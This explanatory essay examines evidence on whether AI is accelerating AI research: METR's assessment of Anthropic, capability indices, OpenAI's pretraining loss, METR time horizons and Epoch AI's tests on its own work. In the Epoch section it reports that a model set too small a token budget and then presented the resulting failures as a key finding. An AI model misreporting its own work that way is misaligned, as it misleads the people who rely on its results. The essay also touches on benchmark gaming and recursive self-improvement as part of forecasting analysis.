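METR's assessment took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to it. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

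Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for models it hadn't released. METR neither asked for nor received access to those models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's scores. ARC Prize, by contrast, had run its own test of GPT-6 Astra.

### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. Models score near zero on a new one and near 100% on an old one, and in between they may improve suddenly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI designed.

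An index of this kind gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be about

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose a = 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 3. A model with ability 2 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If a later model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, its ability must be 4. The same improvement would raise the score on the easy benchmark only from 88% to 98%, so the hard one distinguishes the two models much better. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap between the sets of tests they take.

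Analysts can look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR's main estimate is that the recent slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, which means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong who redrew METR's graph gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

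Two lines always fit past scores at least as well as one, even if the bend between them is only noise. Epoch AI guards against this by fitting several kinds of curve and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fit.

### How much faster the models are improving

Bot Mutiny gives these estimates from the assessment:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
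|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

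This assumption matters because ability has no natural unit, so nobody can check directly that ten points at the top of a capability index represent as much improvement as ten points lower down. If a company's models gain 15 points one year and 29 the next, progress seems to have almost doubled. But if each point in the upper range represents only half as much improvement, progress was steady. A claim that progress has accelerated therefore depends partly on how much improvement a point represents in different parts of the scale.

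METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure would be misleading. The public data aren't enough to tell which is right. The ratio is also sensitive to the earlier rate. If the true earlier rate was 20 points a year rather than 15, a recent rate of 29 is only 1.45 times as fast.

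The unreleased models strengthen the case that the pace has changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could believe Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models make that hard to believe, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

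But a jump and a faster pace could both be real. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. This matters for forecasts because a jump from moving to a larger type of model might not happen again soon. dprkay also notes that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and infers that they are versions of the same pretrained models. If so, the points on the graph are not all independent evidence.

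Some acceleration is therefore likely, but the public numbers alone don't establish a doubling. METR based its overall judgment partly on evidence it can't publish, and even with that evidence the team wasn't unanimous.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is the weakest of its main figures, because the index measures how good the models are regardless of the cause, and there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against.

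METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Other possible causes include hiring, more computing power for experiments, and better training methods. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much AI contributed. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the slope changed.

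The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposes one such factor in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Progress on ECI roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace didn't increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests this may be the same effect of reasoning training, arriving later at Anthropic. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because the agents weren't yet good enough.

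Epoch AI's analysis supports the first half of this argument. Epoch found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. OpenAI's experience shows that a company's pace of progress can double without much help from AI, so the doubling at Anthropic is weaker evidence of such help than it first seems.

If reasoning training caused the doubling, progress should continue at roughly the new pace, but if AI assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, unless something else slows research down. One year of data from a handful of models is too little to distinguish a steady pace from a slowly rising one.

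The interviews are the best public evidence for METR's view. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but the account doesn't establish by how much. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji and estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

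AI's effect also depends on how much progress sped up in total, which is uncertain. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress became 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. Under the rough formula Ryan Greenblatt used for the effect of researchers' productivity, with two thirds of progress coming from better algorithms, a factor of 1.8 requires AI to make researchers about 4.2 times as productive. A factor of 1.3 requires AI to make them about twice as productive. The estimates based on Anthropic's code count ranged from 1.6 to 2.8, closer to 2 than to 4.2. But they describe the second quarter of 2026, and the models had improved by October.

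### Weighing evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

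The assessment revealed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a doubling, and the company said it might plausibly have passed that point, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

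The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

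There are reasons to give METR's judgment a good deal of weight. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, though it accepted the report's conclusion on other grounds. METR's first trial of programmers also produced a result that few AI enthusiasts wanted. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking to confirm what it already believed.

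Anthropic supplied nearly all of the data and could decline METR's requests. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Even an honest assessor can draw the wrong conclusion from it, and other experts can't catch the mistake without seeing the evidence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much secrecy might matter. Suppose a good assessor would report a doubling 70% of the time if the true factor is about 2, and 20% of the time if it is about 1.3. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so a reader who thought the two equally likely should now put the doubling at 78%. But suppose that, because of the secrecy, the reader sees a 30% chance that the assessment is uninformative, in which case the assessor would report a doubling 45% of the time whatever the truth. The ratio then falls to 0.625 / 0.275, or about 2.3, and the reader should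 put the doubling at 69%, which is lower than 78% but still well above the initial 50%.

A finding that outsiders can't inspect may deserve much more confidence if a confidential checker can easily verify it. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld their methods. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Specialists who see the argument can settle whether an algorithm has a mathematical weakness. Nobody can verify METR's 80% this way, because people who saw the same records still disagreed about the cause. The agency's confirmation, however, doesn't show how much the companies' staff helped the models or how many attempts failed.

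### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different measure of progress on November 22. In pretraining, its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that this ability to predict underlies most of what AI systems can do, and proposes loss as a shared measure for AI companies.

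overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave a probability of 37% to what came next. A loss of 0.76 raises this to 47%.

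*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

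The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as the earlier trend would produce in about three and a half years. Loss therefore probably fell very little between GPT-4 and the start of 2026. Another LessWrong commenter, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and computing power that it hadn't been able to use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

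If gw is right, loss is falling rapidly partly because OpenAI is catching up, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. This explanation also doesn't require AIs to have helped with the research. The loss figures can't rule out such help, though, because they measure only how well each model predicts, not who had the ideas.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

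Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the improvement in models isn't reflected in lower loss, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models such as OpenAI's.

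If it did hold, and the rest of the progress kept pace with the fall in loss, OpenAI's models should now be improving almost four times as fast on ECI (0.52 + 0.48 × 7.1 ≈ 3.9), but they aren't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5 on why OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while capability indices don't. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, but presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until somebody tests the hypothesis, the sevenfold figure is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved abruptly, but a poor estimate of how much faster its models' capabilities are improving.

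### Faster progress and runaway progress

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought says METR's assessment made him much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research. It made him moderately more confident that, once this happens, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

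Davidson's reason for the first is that, if the assessment is right, AI already helps researchers more than Davidson had realised and is also improving faster. Full automation would therefore be both nearer and approaching more quickly.

The second depends on whether a feedback loop can speed itself up without more computing power. Davidson divides the loop into three steps:

1. **Better models do more research work.** Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than before, because the amount of useful AI labour grew a great deal while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
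2. **More research work increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.** Davidson thinks this step is slightly stronger. Progress roughly doubled in pace although the growth of training compute didn't speed up, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without extra computing power. But a shortage of computing power could still limit the gain later, at several times today's pace.
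3. **More research effort produces better models.** Davidson thinks this step is a bit stronger, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve.

Faster progress could still support this argument even if AI labour didn't cause it. If hiring and more computing power for experiments didn't cause it either, then the same research effort must have been producing larger gains, which would strengthen the third step instead of the first.

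The first version of Davidson's post, published six days earlier, said the doubling "rules out" strong views about computing bottlenecks. The later wording, that the doubling counts against those views, fits the evidence better because the doubling and AI's share of it are both uncertain. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Chan and Huamani also quote METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

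Mowshowitz found the situation similarly worrying but barely changed any opinions because of the assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic had already put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz therefore expected roughly what METR found. But Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a doubling should have been a surprise.

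## Long tasks with checkable answers and work that needs judgment

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of human work, a more familiar unit than the points on a capability index, which have no meaning outside the index. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. By this measure, AI has improved extremely quickly. But nearly all of the tasks used to measure it have answers that a program can check, and models have done worse when METR and Epoch AI gave them work that needs judgment.

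### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can.
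2. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, because 2 × 2 = 1 × 4.
3. The model attempts each task about six times, with tools and a limit on time and on how much text it can produce.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

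A technical note by METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2 for any β.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics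 problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split them up.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 in the formula gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5, since a lower β means that success falls more slowly with length. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.8.

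The same curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks but reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is unreliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Which figure matters depends on how easily the user can recognise a failure. Someone who wants a computer-checked proof can run the model ten times and keep an attempt that passes. But if a user wants a summary of a legal dispute and has no time to read the documents, the model needs to be right the first time, and the 50% horizon greatly overstates how useful it is to them.

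### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on November 20 that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase them tenfold in a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies doubling every 4.2 months, but the figures come from different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check on METR's estimate. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

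METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR's own grades, which rose from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Both statements can be true if the bar is a minimum standard and METR would want more than that before using a design. Readers need both to see that the models clearly improved over the year without concluding that METR can now leave evaluation design to Claude.

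These grades can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's chart of horizons against release dates is one of the best-known in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The obvious objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than a knowledge worker's job.

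METR agrees, and writes in its answers to common questions that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

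Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's staff use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. By METR's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's should complete about 86% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's staff may not have been using the model with the longest horizon, which could explain some of the 40-point gap, but probably not all of it.

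OpenAI's figures also show that real work can be hard for AI even when the answers are checkable. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A program can usually test whether inference code works and how fast it is. The hard part is presumably fitting new code into a large existing system, which is also where the programmers in METR's first trial found AI least helpful.

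In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that influential forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. Naam uses the scores of the companies' models on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index, to estimate what their 80% horizons should be. The estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed on its internal work and 41 times the one Google observed. Naam's numbers imply that the observed horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

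Part of this gap comes from Naam's conversion. It gives September's best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, whereas METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth of 50% horizons, the conversion overstates the 80% horizon by a factor of about five. Dividing the ratio of 33 by five would reduce it to about 7, which is still a large gap.

Impossible tasks could also distort the comparison, an objection Naam takes up. METR tries to make sure its tasks can be done, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there or find a file that no longer exists. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall (0.80/0.85). If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. An 80% horizon on real work is therefore a harsh measure, and the 46% success rate on tasks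 of two to four hours is easier to interpret.

### Few long tasks, and uncertain lengths

Another objection is that the horizons of the best models depend on a handful of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original collection had only about six samples in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at long tasks in general.

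METR has since added tasks twice. In January 2026 it increased the total from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only five of those 31 had human times, and METR estimated the rest. None was longer than 30 hours. By May, the best models were so close to the limit of what the tasks could measure that METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The second addition, in November, was meant to extend the range. Adding long tasks with proper human times is slow and expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of specialist work.

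METR found that a few tasks could greatly change a model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. It fell to just over seven hours when METR left out the tasks it had made public, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was good at other optimisation problems too, so METR suspected noise rather than cheating.

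The estimated horizon also depends on the curve fitted to the results. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Opus 4.6 had failed some very easy tasks, which flattened the curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

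All of this makes the level of any one horizon uncertain. The doubling time is more certain, because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how quickly horizons double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, so not every correction lowers them.

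The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest, and the newest models would have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

Hours may be as uneven a scale as the points on a capability index, so each doubling on a chart may not represent the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has this problem, because these measures can show which model is better but not by how much. If Lewis is right, no chart can show whether AI as a whole is improving exponentially, only whether some measured quantity is.

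In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) rated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks in METR's data by how often 26 AI systems had solved it, then compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending an AI system's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

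This weakens the evidence for steady exponential progress in the years when models were crossing that range. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. The problem matters less for 2026 models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes, where the relation was close to a straight line. But Nguyen and Fithian's data end with Claude Mythos in May, and they recommend rechecking the relation whenever somebody adds longer tasks. The relation could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, between ten and 30 hours.

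METR defends the exponential curve on the grounds that it fits the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This answers doubts about the shape of the trend in hours, but not Lewis's doubt that hours are the right unit. The best reply to Lewis is probably that hours have a practical meaning even if they are an uneven measure of ability. An employer who learns that AI can now do a three-day job, not just a one-hour job, has learned something useful, at least about jobs like the ones METR tested.

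### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own employees do. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand some of his work over to AI, and it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch then expanded this attempt into a regular test. The tasks fall into five categories and include designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch grades their work by hand against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task.

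| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best Claude model | 65% (Fable 5.1) | about 82% (Fable 5.2) |
| Best OpenAI model | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

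Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the October pieces if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% isn't comparable to a decent exam result. Models also tend to meet the easier items on the rubric, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run.

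One mistake can also ruin otherwise good work. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose the models in such an experiment would answer 80% of the questions correctly if they had room to finish. If the budget cuts off 22% of runs at random, the measured score is 0.78 × 80%, or about 62%. The write-up would mislead anyone who relied on it, even if the code was tidy, the arithmetic correct and the charts clear. A person who saw that many blank answers would probably check the settings before writing about the models' limitations. An automatic test would have caught the error only if somebody had anticipated it.

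A model can score well on a rubric on average without passing any task. Suppose a task has ten essential items, and a model has the same independent probability of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 91% | 39% |
| 95% | 60% |

Real items aren't independent, and some matter more than others. But the table suggests why complete successes can stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common. A model at 82% would seldom deliver finished work, while one that made half as many mistakes would do so more than a third of the time. So when no model passed any task in November, that was good evidence that Epoch still needs its staff today, but it doesn't tell us much about whether Epoch will need them next year.

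Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Dropping the task is sensible for a test meant to measure what models still can't do, but, as with the solved problems removed from FrontierMath, it means that "no model passed any task" is partly a result of how Epoch chooses its tasks.

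In the harder design task, Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic, but nobody had written down a rule for how much information to include. The model's graphic was too cluttered with information to communicate anything effectively, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart.

### Why checkable work improves fastest

Epoch AI found in April that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but it warned that the finding might not hold in other areas. The three were the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. AI companies have specifically tried to improve their models in these areas, where a program can easily check the answers.

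Tasks with checkable answers are well suited to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The program can mark millions of attempts with little human effort. But an experienced researcher has to judge a research plan. The researcher needs an hour to read it, may disagree with colleagues about it, and may not know for a year whether it was any good.

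The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, complicates this explanation. It tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. A program can also score this test automatically, yet a single straight line fitted the results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. If so, checkable answers make rapid progress possible, but models improve fastest on the kinds of task that companies train them to do. The evidence is thin, though, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared.

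Companies could try to make up for the shortage of human graders by having one model grade another's work. Such a grader would have to score arguments, which models did worse than people in METR's philosophy task. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model trained to satisfy a grader with these faults could learn to produce work that scores well, such as a crowded chart, instead of work that a good editor would accept. Human-written rubrics like Epoch's may help by breaking a judgment into smaller questions that a model can answer more reliably, but they can reward only the qualities their authors thought to include.

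### How far the gains carry over

People generally agree that models are better at checkable tasks than at work that needs judgment, but they disagree about whether judgment is improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point or much more slowly.

Over a few years, it makes a large difference whether models improve at judgment-heavy work as fast as they do at checkable work, or more slowly. Suppose that a model's horizon on judgment-heavy work is a hundredth of its horizon on checkable work, and that both double every 3.6 months. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so judgment-heavy work stays about two years behind. Now suppose that the horizon for judgment-heavy work doubles only every 7.2 months. After one year, the gap will have grown from a factor of 100 to more than 300. METR's finding of similar trends in other fields supports the first scenario, although those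 trends also came from benchmarks. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's results in June and October supports the second, but it covers only a few months and depends on the very demanding 80% standard.

Epoch's two rounds of tests gave mixed results. Within weeks, the share of rubric items that Anthropic's best model missed fell from 35% with Fable 5.1 to about 18% with Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's average didn't change. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 17 points apart on Epoch's tests, even though they have roughly equal scores on the ECI, a collection of mostly checkable benchmarks.

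The ECI score was therefore a poor guide to which model would do Epoch's work better. If gains on checkable tasks carried over automatically, two models with the same ECI score should have done about equally well. Anthropic may have trained its model more on open-ended office work, or the model may suit the way Epoch writes its instructions. Either way, the jump to 82% also counts against the view that judgment is beyond current methods, since AI had failed everything Ho gave it in February.

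The comparison covers only two pairs of models, a limited number of tasks and a single employer. Hand grading adds some noise, and graders may favour styles they like. A stronger test would keep the same tasks for several years, including those that models learn to do, and mix in work by people so that graders couldn't tell which was which. It would also include judgments whose quality becomes clear only later, such as which of ten research projects is worth funding. Companies can't easily train a model on such judgments, so steady improvement at them would be good evidence that skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgment.

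## Arguments from achievements to AGI

People can agree that AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem and that no model met Epoch AI's standard on a single office task, and still disagree about whether AGI is near. The disagreement is usually over one of four arguments. Two are arguments that AGI is here or close, and two are arguments that the achievements are weak evidence for it.

### Models already do most expert tasks

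Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, concluded in November that Anthropic's newest public model was "almost" AGI. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, had used the model before its release. The argument goes like this:

1. AGI means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.
2. Claude Fable 5.2 often works at that level, in fields as different as hardware, business and literature.
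3. It still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.
4. Therefore it is almost AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

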